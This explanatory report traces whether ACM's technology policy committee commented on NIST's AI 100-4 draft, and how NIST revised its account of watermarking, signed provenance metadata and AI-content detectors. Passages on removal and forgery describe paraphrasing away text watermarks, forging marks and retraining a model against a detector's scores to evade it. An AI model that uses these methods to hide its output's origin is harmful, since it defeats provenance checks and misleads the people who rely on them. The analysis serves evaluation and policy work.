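# ACM's U.S. Technology Policy Committee and NIST's report on synthetic content (AI 100-4)

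## Did ACM's committee comment on NIST's draft?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a scientific society for computing, often responds to government requests for comment through its U.S. Technology Policy Committee, but the committee apparently did not comment on the draft of AI 100-4. It is not on the list of commenters kept by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it mentions no comment in its annual report, and no copy has surfaced elsewhere. NIST, the part of the US Department of Commerce that develops measurement methods and technical standards, published the draft for public comment in April 2024. The draft covers ways to label, trace and detect AI-generated images, video, audio and text.

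There is no known committee critique of the draft to trace into the final report, which NIST published that November. The evidence for this is good but has a few gaps, and judging them takes some knowledge of what NIST was doing and how the committee works.

### What NIST was writing

Section 4.5(a) of President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued on October 30, 2023, required the Secretary of Commerce to send a report on synthetic content to the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the president's national security adviser. The order defines synthetic content as information that algorithms, including AI, have generated or significantly altered. NIST explained on its page *Develop a report on authenticating, labeling, or detecting synthetic content* that its own document would go out for public comment and then inform the Secretary's report.

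The report's first readers were government officials who wanted to know which tools existed and how well they worked. It covered ways to authenticate, label and detect content, and to prevent AI systems from producing child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. It also covered how to test the software used for these tasks. NIST has no regulatory authority, so the report could not bind companies.

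The definitions here follow the final version of NIST's report, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024). A watermark is a signal embedded in the content itself, such as in an image's pixels or a text's choice of words, so that software can look for it later. Metadata is information that travels with a file but sits outside its pixels, sound or words; a cryptographic signature can reveal later changes to the metadata. Provenance data is information about where content came from and how it changed, and either a watermark or metadata can carry it. A detector is software that judges whether AI made a piece of content by looking for provenance data or other traces of AI.

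NIST published a general request for information on December 21, 2023, and closed it on February 2, 2024. It used the responses in drafting *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), which it released on April 29 with three companion drafts: AI 600-1, on managing the risks of generative AI; SP 800-218A, on secure software development; and AI 100-5, a plan for international work on AI standards. Comments were due by 11:59 p.m. Eastern Time on June 2. On an opening page of the synthetic content draft, NIST asked whether its coverage was complete and clear. It also asked about watermarking methods it had missed, ways to test and audit these techniques, and possible future standards.

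NIST's editorial review board approved the final report on November 18, 2024. According to DataGuidance's *AI Safety Institute publishes NIST AI 100-4 on Transparency and Synthetic Content* (2024), NIST announced its publication on November 20 as a product of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST. President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

### How the committee takes a position

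ACM describes the committee as its point of contact with all branches of the US government on information technology policy. Volunteers do most of the work, through standing subcommittees. In its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report of the ACM U.S. Technology Policy Committee* (2024), the committee reported around 200 members and eight subcommittees, including one on AI and algorithmic accountability under Jeanna Matthews. Members talk mostly over email lists and meet online about once a quarter. A small executive group and a larger Secretariat decide on formal positions after a set process of drafting, review and approval. These positions are the committee's and not necessarily those of ACM as a whole. However, under the committee's later *Operating Procedures* (2025), ACM's president (or a delegate) and its chief executive sit on the Executive Committee ex officio.

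The approval process matters here because committee members can also write to NIST as private individuals, and some have. NIST received both kinds of comments on its AI Risk Management Framework, a general guide to handling AI risks. In August 2021 the committee filed its *Comments in Response to RFI on NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2021), recommending ACM's code of ethics and a set of principles on algorithmic transparency. That December several of the committee's experts jointly sent NIST personal comments on a concept paper for the framework. These dealt with the committee's own subject but are not a committee position. In 2022 the committee itself commented on the first full draft.

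Seven of the submissions on AI 100-4 are in the names of individuals, none of whom is listed as an officer in the committee's annual report. One of them could still be an ordinary member, since the report does not list all members, but a personal letter would not show whether the committee itself commented.

In its 2022 comments, the ACM US Technology Policy Committee asked NIST to sort risks into tiers, with threats to human life presumably at the top, and to recommend specific safeguards for each tier. It also wanted the definition of AI widened to cover automated decision systems that follow fixed rules and learn nothing from data. In an appendix of comments keyed to page and line, the committee called the draft's inverse relation between trustworthiness and risk "too reductionist" and objected that the draft used "AI" and "machine learning" interchangeably after distinguishing them earlier.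 Comments like these let readers check how the agency handled each point in the next version of a document, but the committee's comments are missing for AI 100-4, so readers can't make that check.

### The lists of commenters

NIST's list of comments on the AI 100-4 draft has 48 entries. They include Adobe, Intel, the RAND Corporation and the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the group behind a widely used standard for signed metadata. The names "ACM", "Association for Computing Machinery" and "U.S. Technology Policy Committee" do not appear on the list.

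NIST's list would prove little if it left out comments sent through the government's portal, regulations.gov, since people could comment there as well as by email or post. But in its Federal Register notice of May 7, NIST (2024) promised to post all relevant, on-time comments on both the portal and its own website. There is some evidence that it did. The comment from the Future of Privacy Forum (2024), a think tank, is marked "Filed online at regulations.gov" and dated May 29, and the forum appears on NIST's list with the same date.

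The committee's earlier use of the portal supports the same conclusion. In July 2021 it used the web form to submit *Comment on FR Doc # 2021-12619* (2021), on access to voting, and NIST posted it on its website under the committee's name.

Lateness would probably not explain the gap either. NIST warned that it might not consider comments sent after the deadline, but it still listed some late ones. Its list for AI 100-5 includes a comment from June 18, and its list for AI 600-1 includes one from June 26, more than three weeks late.

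The committee might also have raised synthetic content in a comment on one of the companion drafts. The most likely one is AI 600-1, which covers the risks of generative AI in general, but ACM does not appear on its list. ACM is also not on the AI 100-5 list or the one that NIST (2024) keeps for SP 800-218A. These two lists are weaker evidence because their entries begin at B, although the index on the SP 800-218A page includes an A, so an entry under "ACM" or "Association" could have dropped out. Neither document is about synthetic content, though, so a gap in those lists would matter much less than one in the list for AI 100-4.

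The earlier request for information drew far more responses. NIST lists 242, including submissions from the engineering society IEEE and the Computing Research Association's Computing Community Consortium, two of the organisations closest to ACM. It lists none from ACM itself. Thirteen of the submissions are anonymous, but the committee's known filings with NIST all bear its name, and it had no obvious reason to file this one anonymously.

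A better reason for caution is that the list for that request does not name every organisation that responded. The American Action Forum's *Comments for the Record* contain a response to the request, with advice on watermarking and content provenance, but the forum's name is not on NIST's list. NIST may have entered the comment under a staff member's name, or the comment may never have reached the list. Either could have happened to ACM, but it would also have had to happen on the AI 100-4 list, to an organisation whose filings NIST had posted correctly before.

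### The committee's own account

The committee's annual report covers July 1, 2023 to June 30, 2024, which includes NIST's whole comment period. It lists eleven policy products, none of them addressed to NIST. Nine are comments, responses or letters to federal bodies, including the Copyright Office on AI and copyright, the Office of Management and Budget on agencies' use of AI, and the Federal Election Commission on fraudulent misrepresentation. The other two are free-standing statements, including one from October 2023 on systems for detecting AI-generated content. The latest item on the list, a statement on digital accessibility rules, is dated May 31, two days before NIST's deadline.

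The list of eleven products may be incomplete. The committee calls them its "principal" products and refers readers to a page on ACM's website for all recent ones. The committee's report was also posted unfinished, with a bracketed note still asking the chair, Larry Medsker, to help identify which bulletin authors belong to the committee for some technical bulletins. The list could have omitted a short letter to NIST, but it would be strange to leave off a page-by-page critique like the one of 2022, particularly in a year when the committee listed so much other work on AI.

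On July 18, 2024, about six weeks after the AI 100-4 deadline, the committee filed *Comments in Response to NITRD Request for Information* (2024) with the federal office that coordinates research on networking and information technology. The request, issued on June 18, concerned digital twins, which are computer models that mirror a physical object or system. The committee produced five recommendations in a month, slightly less time than NIST had allowed for AI 100-4. One proposed that NIST's Information Technology Laboratory develop standards. The committee could clearly answer a federal request that quickly, and it had no quarrel with NIST that would have kept it from commenting. It is unknown why it did not comment on AI 100-4.

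### Where a filing could still be

The final report does not identify who commented on the draft. In it, NIST thanks "the community" and a handful of its own staff and guest researchers. The sentence crediting "public feedback and consultations with diverse stakeholders" had already appeared word for word in the draft.

A committee comment could still have gone unnoticed in two places. The first is docket NIST-2024-0001 on regulations.gov, which all four drafts shared. People commenting through the portal had to enter the number and title of the draft they were addressing, so a comment without that label could be in the docket but missing from the AI 100-4 list. The second is the policy-products page on ACM's website, where the committee keeps its fuller record. A comment in either place would overturn the answer given here, but that seems unlikely on the present evidence.

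The committee's older letters to NIST do not fill the gap. In 2022 the committee urged the agency to recommend processes for "maintaining data provenance", but in the principles it had sent NIST the year before, that term means a description of how the builders of an algorithm collected their training data. It does not refer to the kind of provenance relevant to AI 100-4, such as a signed history attached to a photograph. The closest thing to a committee view on synthetic content from before the draft is its October 2023 statement on detection, issued almost seven months before NIST published the draft.

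## What did NIST say about watermarks and provenance data, and what changed after the comments?

In both the April 2024 draft and the November 2024 final report, NIST concluded that watermarks and metadata can help people find out where content came from, but that neither is enough alone. It substantially revised its account of how they fail. In the final report, NIST stated more bluntly how easily people can remove watermarks, gave forgery its own subsection, and made weaker claims about digital signatures. At least one addition follows a commenter's wording almost exactly. No evidence links any of the changes to ACM's committee, which apparently did not comment.

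### How watermarks work

Some watermarks are meant to be noticed, like the logo across a stock photo. Most of NIST's section 3.1.1 covers covert watermarks, which people can't see or hear but software can detect. To make one, a designer picks a property that software can alter slightly without spoiling the content, and a rule for the alterations that a detector can check later. The crudest method in NIST's draft overwrites the last binary digit of chosen pixels, which barely changes their colour. Other methods shift the balance of frequencies in a picture or recording, or hide a pattern in the random noise from which many image generators start.

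In the final report, NIST added another way to watermark content, by restricting a model to a set of outputs that unmarked content would rarely fall into by accident. It also put accurate detection, which the draft's list had left out, at the top of its list of desirable qualities for a watermark.

Section 3.1.1.2 of both versions covers trade-offs, and the final version explains them much more clearly. NIST now compares a watermark to a noisy communication channel. The designer can alter the content only to a limited extent, and can use those alterations to repeat one short message many times, which makes it hard to erase, or to fit in more information. A mark that only identifies content as AI-made can be repeated many times, but adding a user's details leaves less room for repetition. Allowing more alterations eases this trade-off but distorts the content more.

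### A text watermark, worked through

Text leaves little room for a watermark because changing even one word can alter the meaning of a sentence, whereas changing one pixel in an image does no harm. In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland published a scheme for watermarking text, which NIST cited in both versions of its report. The scheme is now dated, but its arithmetic is simple and explains several of the limits NIST described.

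Before choosing each token (a word or part of a word), the model feeds the preceding text into a hash function, a formula that turns any input into a random-looking number. It uses that number to sort its vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, then makes green tokens more likely without ruling out red ones. The result looks like ordinary prose to readers, but a detector with the secret rule can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens.

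Unmarked text should contain green words only about as often as chance allows. The detector measures any surplus with a score:

z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

Here T is the number of words, γ is the share of words expected to be green by chance, and g is the number of green words found. The top of the fraction is the surplus of green words, and the bottom is the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

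In a 200-word text with half the vocabulary green, chance alone gives about 100 green words, give or take 7. If the detector finds 130, z is about 4.2, and fewer than 1 in 50,000 unmarked texts would score that high. If someone then replaces half the words with unmarked ones, the 100 remaining words include about 65 green ones, and the 100 new words include about 50 by chance. So g falls to about 115 and z to about 2.1, a score that roughly 1 in 50 unmarked texts would reach. A teacher checking a few hundred unmarked essays would find several that score this high.

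The real drop would be larger, because each replaced word also changes the lists for the next word. But z rises with the length of the text. An 800-word text with the same share of green words as the edited one would contain about 460 of them, which would bring z back to 4.2.

The studies that NIST summarised in section 3.1.1.3 of the final report fit this pattern. Repeated machine paraphrasing cut the detection rate for texts of about 225 words to 20%. In more practical tests, paraphrasing made watermarks much harder to detect in short texts but only slightly harder in texts over about 400 words. A watermark also can't be embedded where there is only one sensible continuation, as in NIST's example of "1 + 1 =", because the model has no choice of words to bias.

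### Removal and forgery

In a short passage of the draft headed "Adversarial tampering", NIST acknowledged that researchers had evaded and forged watermarks, but added that attacks on stronger kinds, such as those applied with cryptography, were "difficult to execute by comparison". NIST removed that reassurance from the final report. In section 3.1.1.3, it wrote that "most current watermarking schemes have been consistently found vulnerable to removal" and spent more than a page on the evidence.

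Some of that evidence is mathematical. Researchers have proved that any image watermark can be removed if the marked image's pixels stay close to those of the unmarked original. The proof does not cover schemes that build the mark into the image from the start of generation, but researchers have removed some of those marks in practice. Several proofs also show that text watermarks can fail against a determined editor, but they depend on assumptions about the editor's computing power and skill that may not hold in real cases. NIST also reported a result more favorable to detection. With enough separate samples from the same source, a detector should be able to tell that the source is an AI, which would help a platform monitoring a suspicious account more than a reader with a single paragraph.

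Forgery means putting a false watermark on content, for example to make a real photograph look AI-made or an offensive text appear to come from a particular company's model. NIST mentioned forgery in a few clauses of the draft, then gave it a subsection in the final report and expanded the definition of a secure watermark to cover attempts "to insert forged watermarks". In one line of research on text, detectors attributed forged passages to another model 80% of the time. For images, forgery reduced detectors' performance by about 5 to 20%, depending on the watermark. Researchers have studied forgery less in audio and video.

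Designers want a text watermark to survive light editing, but that robustness also allows a kind of forgery. Someone can insert a few toxic words into a harmless watermarked passage, and the intact watermark can still make the altered text appear authentic. Cryptographically authenticating the embedded data could make forgery harder, but it would use some of the watermark's limited capacity.

Many people who want unmarked output can get it without attacking the watermark. Most watermarking happens in software that runs alongside the model, so anyone with that source code can switch it off. NIST made this point in almost the same words in both versions of the report. It hoped for research into models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, would produce marked output without extra software. But it noted that even a model trained to watermark its output may stop doing so after a little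 more training.

### Metadata and what a signature proves

Metadata can hold far more information than a watermark, such as the time and place of creation, the tool used, and a history of edits, but it is easier to lose. Social media platforms often strip it from uploaded files, sometimes to protect users' privacy, and it is lost when someone copies text from one application to another.

The usual remedy is to keep a second copy of the metadata in a database and give people a way to find it. In the draft, NIST described one way, the digital fingerprint, which is a short code that software computes from the content. In section 3.1.2.1 of the final report, NIST added a second, in which a watermark carries an identifier that leads to the database entry. A fingerprint needs no change to the content, but the strictest kind stops matching after any edit. A watermark can survive some edits, but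 it needs room for the identifier.

Metadata can be lost, or it can be false and mislead people. Digital signatures are the main defence against false metadata. A camera or editing program uses a private key to compute a signature from the content and its metadata, and anyone with the matching public key can then check that neither has changed since signing. In section 3.1.2.1 of the draft, NIST wrote that a signature "can provide confidence about the contents of the metadata". By November it was more careful, writing in section 3.1.2.2 of the final report that a signature "merely serves a notarization function". This means the signature records that the signer vouched for the metadata, but the signer may be wrong. For example, a camera could sign a photograph that its own built-in AI had already altered.

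Signing also has weaknesses, and NIST's final report lists more of them than the draft did. The draft covered software that tricks people into signing the wrong file or changes the data just before signing. Section 3.1.2.5 of the final report adds stolen keys, a particular worry for cameras because an offline device has to store its key internally. It also adds attacks on the companies that certify who owns which key. Attackers occasionally break into one of these companies and could then issue themselves a valid certificate in someone else's name.

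NIST also greatly expanded its account of the standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which relies on lists of trusted certifiers. It said that most of the evaluation had come from C2PA itself, in an exercise on how the system might harm people, and that some outside experts had raised concerns about the standard's security and complexity. NIST suggested further analysis and testing by simulated attack, and noted that studies of harm don't establish whether metadata delivers its intended benefits.

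### Privacy and adoption

In both versions, NIST warned that metadata can reveal where, when and by whom a picture was taken, sometimes without the user's knowledge. In the draft, it made a general recommendation that users should opt in. In section 3.1.2.4 of the final report, it conceded that such recommendations are unenforceable and that a careless or malicious toolmaker could ignore them. It also added that if metadata points to a web address for further details, whoever runs that address can track the people checking the file.

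Section 3.1.1.5, on the privacy of watermarks, is new. A platform can delete metadata to protect a user, but a covert watermark is designed to survive attempts to remove it, and the user may not know it exists. This complicates NIST's own suggestion to combine a durable watermark with signed metadata, because the combination makes provenance harder to lose but also makes any personal information in the watermark harder to remove.

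Provenance data works only if toolmakers support a common format, users switch it on and platforms stop stripping it. NIST noted in section 3.1.2.6 that news organisations would have particular trouble, since they often buy pictures from freelancers and eyewitnesses who lack the right tools or certificates. If every AI company uses its own watermark, people must try a separate detector for each. Making the detection method public would solve that but would also help forgers. NIST added a sentence to the summary to warn that most of these techniques may be "years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices".

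The draft's summary listed asserting ownership of content as one of four uses for these techniques, and its list of harms included copyright problems. The corresponding passage of the final report omits both. NIST also broke up section 3.1.3, which had covered images, text, audio and video in turn. That section had classed several ways of guessing whether AI wrote a text as methods of tracking provenance. NIST moved two of them, measures of how predictable and repetitive a text is, to the section on detection.

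NIST also cut two passages on fairness from the watermarking section, which is less clearly an improvement. One concerned poorer regions with less capacity to adopt watermarks. In the other, NIST had warned that people with disabilities or limited language skills, who may rely on AI to write, could face discrimination if platforms label their work. NIST added a section, 3.3, with more on how audiences respond to labels, and warned there that flawed provenance information might do more harm than none. But that warning is about the effect on readers, and the people whose work is labeled got less attention than before.

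### What two commenters asked for

Two comments on the draft, from organisations with very different interests, show how far NIST met specific requests. Neither organisation speaks for ACM's committee.

The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonprofit that works on civil rights and liberties online, praised the draft as thorough in its *Comment on NIST AI 100-4* (2024) and made three main recommendations. CDT said NIST should set out a process for AI developers, platforms, researchers, civil society and users to work together. NIST should also say which companies ought to give independent researchers access to data, since the draft called for more research at least eight times without explaining how to do it. Finally, it should treat child sexual abuse material separately from intimate images of adults made or shared without consent, because an image usually doesn't show whether the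 person consented.

NIST did little about the first two. It still called for coordination in the conclusion of the final report but did not propose a process. Its lists of research topics on watermarks and metadata became longer and more precise, but they did not name anyone who should supply the data. On the third, NIST kept both kinds of imagery in one chapter, with cautions about consent. CDT had also made two smaller suggestions, that NIST look at warning messages for people who try to generate abusive images and at existing databases such as StopNCII, which helps victims block the spread of their pictures. Both topics appear in the final report, and the sources NIST cited for them are not in the draft's bibliography.

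Verance (2024), which sells watermarking technology and so had a commercial interest in what NIST wrote about it, complained that NIST had overlooked the use of watermarks as pointers to metadata. It also noted that the draft cited two broadcasting standards, ATSC A/334 and A/335, but left out A/336, which covers the retrieval of the metadata. NIST fixed both omissions. Its new entry for A/336 describes "publication and retrieval of timed metadata from network servers in service of authentication". The same thirteen words appear in Verance's comment, so NIST copied them from Verance unless both took them from a third document.

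Verance argued that forging a label does much more damage than removing one. Once trustworthy content routinely carries a label, it reasoned, people will be wary of anything without one, so removing a label only makes content look suspicious, while a forged label leads people to trust a lie. NIST expanded its discussion of forgery but did not rank it above removal. Verance's argument seems right to me only once labels are routine, and they aren't yet.

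Verance's ranking depends on nearly all content being labeled. As long as most content has no label, a missing one doesn't arouse suspicion, so someone can pass off a fake as ordinary content just by removing its label.

Verance also asked NIST to define "tampering" clearly, since the draft had used the word loosely. NIST replaced that heading with separate ones for removal and forgery, which removes much of the confusion. Two of Verance's other complaints were overstated. It said NIST had not considered attacks on metadata at all, but section 3.1.2.3 of the draft describes several attacks on digital signatures. It also said the draft's references on watermark security dealt only with removal, but the draft cited a 2023 paper by Mehrdad Saberi and colleagues that covers forged image watermarks. NIST cited that paper again in the final report's subsection on forgery.

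It is hard to say who or what caused these changes, except for the A/336 entry. Dozens of others commented on the draft, and some may have made the same points. Several of the papers NIST cited on forgery also appeared between February and June 2024, so its staff could have expanded that subsection without any prompting.

### The committee's G7 comments and later evidence

ACM's committee had commented earlier, on October 24, 2023, on draft principles from the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 effort to agree on guidance for developers of advanced AI. The principles that the G7 adopted six days later encourage developers to build tools for authenticating content and tracing its provenance, and they mention watermarking. No readable copy of the committee's comments has turned up, so its view on these tools, if it gave one, is unknown.

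NIST's evidence ends in the autumn of 2024, so its figures are a poor guide to how well current watermarks hold up. A European Commission study from May 2026 on marking AI-generated text should offer more recent evidence, but its text could not be found either, so it is unclear whether newer methods have overcome the weaknesses NIST found.

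## How did NIST treat detection, and does it agree with the committee's published view?

NIST and ACM's committee both say that detectors make serious mistakes and can harm the people they wrongly implicate. But the committee advised institutions on how to use detectors, while NIST mostly described how detectors work and how to test them. Neither version of NIST's report contradicts the committee's six recommendations, though most of them don't appear in either version. Later tests support the committee's central claim, at least for text.

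### The committee's 2023 statement

On October 18, 2023, the committee issued a statement of principles on systems that detect AI-generated content. Its lead author was Simson Garfinkel, chair of the committee's digital governance subcommittee. According to ACM's news release, *Can We Ensure That Systems for Detecting Generative AI Are Accurate* (2023), the committee knew of no detector reliable enough to be the only basis for "critical, potentially life- and career-altering decisions". A blog post by ACM's special interest group on AI (SIGAI), *GenAI* (2023), had summarised the unfinished statement a month earlier. In that version, a detector's output could be a useful preliminary assessment but not proof.

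Garfinkel's technical argument was that a good detector helps people build a generator that evades it. A detector typically gives each text a score for how likely it is to be AI-made. A developer can have a model write thousands of texts, run them through the detector, and adjust the model to write more like the ones that pass as human. Someone can then train a new detector on the adjusted model's output, but the developer can use that detector the same way. Ambuj Tewari (2025), a statistician at the University of Michigan, made the related point that detectors have to be publicly available to be useful, which makes them easier to evade.

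This argument explains why detectors miss AI-made content, but the committee's recommendations are mostly about false positives. The two errors are connected because a detector flags everything that scores above some cutoff. As AI writing becomes more like human writing, their scores overlap more. To keep catching the same share of AI text, the detector's operator has to lower the cutoff, and the detector then flags more human work.

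The committee made six recommendations:

1. Detectors should automatically flag images and other media for rejection only if they very rarely reject human work and people can appeal to a human.
2. Institutions should generally not reject text automatically in high-stakes cases, such as coursework, admissions, credit and jobs, even if they allow appeals.
3. Organisations that use detectors should adopt codes of conduct or similar rules requiring their members to follow the organisation's AI policies.
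4. People should be able to contest any adverse decision that relied even partly on an AI system's output.
5. People who evaluate content should receive ongoing training in how to check it.
6. Governments and companies should fund more research on better detectors, their effects and their users.

In the news release, Garfinkel urged all institutions to hold off on systems that automatically detect and discard AI content. This went a little further than the first recommendation, which would allow such a system for images if it met the committee's conditions, but ACM gave no figure for an "exceedingly low" risk of false rejections.

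### Why false positives matter

Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which 1,000 are AI-made. If its detector flags 90% of the AI-made essays and 2% of the human ones, it flags 900 AI-made essays and 180 human ones, so one in six flagged essays is human work.

If only 100 of the essays are AI-made, the same detector catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 198 of the other 9,900. Now 198 of the 288 flagged essays, or more than two thirds, are human work. In general:

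share of flagged essays that are human = f(1−p) / (f(1−p) + cp)

Here p is the share of essays that are AI-made, c is the share of AI-made essays that the detector catches, and f is the share of human essays that it wrongly flags. When p is small, false positives outnumber correct flags.

The detector's overall accuracy rises from 97.2% of essays in the first case to 97.9% in the second, even though most of its accusations become wrong. In an appendix to the final report, NIST warned that uneven numbers of AI-made and human examples can heavily skew accuracy.

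### Detectors in the draft and the final report

Both versions of AI 100-4 cover detection by software and detection with people's help. Detectors look for visible traces, such as shadows that don't match the lighting or a face that blinks oddly, and for statistical patterns that only software can pick up. For text, a detector may measure how predictable the words are, or have a language model rewrite the passage and compare the result with the original.

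The two versions differ on how often detectors are right. In the table, AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random AI-made item higher than a random human-made one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Medium | Draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Accuracy 52–76%, or 50–62% after compression or resizing | Accuracy 50–70% when the generator is unfamiliar |
| Video | Accuracy 62–99% | Accuracy 62–99% |
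| Audio | Accuracy 50–99% | Accuracy from 50% to well above 90% |
| Text | No figures | Near chance for short texts; AUC about 90% at around 750 words |

In the draft, NIST wrote that performance on unprocessed images "remains high", although the low end of the range it gave was barely better than chance. The final report omits that phrase and instead describes "substantial error rates" on images from unfamiliar generators.

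The section on text changed more. In the final report, NIST added that detectors mislabel English text as AI-made more often when the writer isn't a native speaker. A low average false positive rate could therefore hide a much higher rate for some students or job applicants.

NIST also added a passage that closely matches Garfinkel's argument. Both versions describe detection as a "cat-and-mouse game", but in the final report NIST explained that anyone with a model's weights can retrain it using a detector's results. Detectors may then do no better than chance, or worse, on the retrained model's output. Few students would retrain a model themselves, but one person could do it and share the model.

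The advice on testing also moved closer to the committee's concerns. In the draft, NIST highlighted AUC and a curve that plots missed AI content against false positives. In the final report, NIST cited some experts' objection that AUC, accuracy and similar scores balance the two errors, even though false positives can be "extremely damaging". Some researchers instead fix the false positive rate at a very low level, such as 0.01%, and measure how much AI content the detector still catches. At that rate, the university in the example would wrongly flag about one essay.

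### How the six recommendations compare

NIST wrote a technical overview that omits most educational and regulatory measures, so it didn't necessarily disagree with a recommendation it left out.

The final report partly agrees with the committee on false rejections. It suggests testing detectors at a very low false positive rate, which would show whether a detector meets the committee's standard, but it doesn't set a limit. The draft called false positives dangerous but didn't suggest this test. Neither version mentions appeals to a human. Both suggest collecting users' feedback on false positives, which could improve the detector but wouldn't reverse a decision.

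NIST's draft is closer to the committee's view on high-stakes text than its final report is. In the draft, under the heading "High-risk applications", NIST raised concerns about "immature text detection techniques", described wrongful accusations against students, and noted research suggesting that some detectors may be unsuitable for some purposes. In the final report, it removed the heading and the word "immature". It kept the accusations, but as an example of why users need to know how uncertain a detector's results are. NIST doesn't advise schools or employers against automatically rejecting text in either version.

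Neither version covers codes of conduct for organisations that use detectors, or a right to contest decisions. In the draft, NIST did write that explainable results could help users understand how a detector reached its verdict. That might help a student challenge an accusation, if the school shared the explanation. In the final report, NIST only suggested that testers consider explainability.

Neither version recommends training for human evaluators, and the final report raises doubts about how well they can detect synthetic content. In the draft, NIST wrote that people who help detect AI text can improve over time. In the final report, NIST cited a 2023 study in which experienced chatbot users judged 61% to 100% of answers correctly, depending on the language and subject. But people did no better than chance in another 2023 study of text, and close to chance in a 2024 study of audio and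 images.

These results complicate the committee's advice on appeals as well as training. A reviewer who only rereads a flagged essay may be guessing too. An appeal would be more useful if the reviewer looked at other evidence, such as earlier drafts, or talked to the student about the work.

NIST and the committee agreed most clearly on the need for research. Both versions of AI 100-4 call for work on better detectors, how well people can assist detectors, and how people respond to them. The committee also asked for more funding, which neither version does.

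### What tests have found since

In April 2024, the month it published the draft, NIST also launched a pilot study in its GenAI program, which tests generators and detectors. Some teams built systems to summarise about 25 news articles in no more than 250 words, and others built detectors to tell these summaries from human-written ones. The study had three rounds for detectors and two for generators, so teams could improve their systems between rounds.

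Iyer, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *2024 NIST GenAI (Pilot Study)*, found that the detectors were "reasonably effective" and improved over the rounds. Some detectors could spot summaries from almost every generator, but some generators could fool most detectors. The detectors did better than one would expect from Garfinkel's remark that AI-made text and images "cannot be reliably detected today."

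However, the pilot provides little evidence about wrongful accusations. The first round included only 40 human summaries and the second 100, so one false positive in the second round meant a rate of 1%. One measure Iyer and colleagues used allowed a false positive rate of 10%, which would wrongly flag 900 essays in the first university example. The pilot also left out text that people write with some help from AI, which is probably common in schools.

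*Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, published in November 2026, reports a stricter test. It compared a new detector called CPD with several others on 2,000 pairs of human and AI-made texts, using eight AI models. With the cutoff set to wrongly flag 5% of human texts, CPD caught between 82% and 91% of the text from seven of the models. On the eighth, GPT-OSS-20B, it caught only 37%, while the best other detector caught 60%.

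NIST's final report left open whether an AUC of 95% is good enough, and one of these results helps answer that. CPD had that AUC on text from the model Qwen2.5-72B and caught 82% of the AI-made texts. If it did equally well on the 10,000 essays in the first example, it would flag 824 AI-made essays and 450 human ones, so more than a third of the flagged essays would be human work. If only 100 of the essays were AI-made, about six in seven flagged essays would be human work.

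Detectors would probably do worse in practice. The researchers could use the test texts to set a separate cutoff for each AI model, but a university would have to choose a cutoff in advance without knowing which models its students use. Several of the eight models were also more than two years old by then.

Newer language models are not dependable detectors either. In *Using LLMs to Detect LLM-Generated Texts* (2026), fifteen models judged text from themselves and one another. They were right 76.5% of the time on average, but results varied widely between pairings. The newest models earned most of the highest scores, particularly when judging text from older ones. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) concluded that benchmark accuracy alone is not a reliable guide to real-world performance and suggested combining detectors with human review.

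For text, these results support the committee's 2023 claim that no available detector was reliable enough to be the sole basis for critical decisions. They don't rule out a commercial detector with far fewer false positives, but its maker would need a very large test to demonstrate such a low rate. At a false positive rate of 0.01%, a test on 10,000 human-written texts would produce only one false positive on average.

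Recent evidence for images is more limited. NIST scheduled new GenAI challenges on text and image watermarks for October 2026, but still listed its challenge on detecting AI-made images as upcoming.
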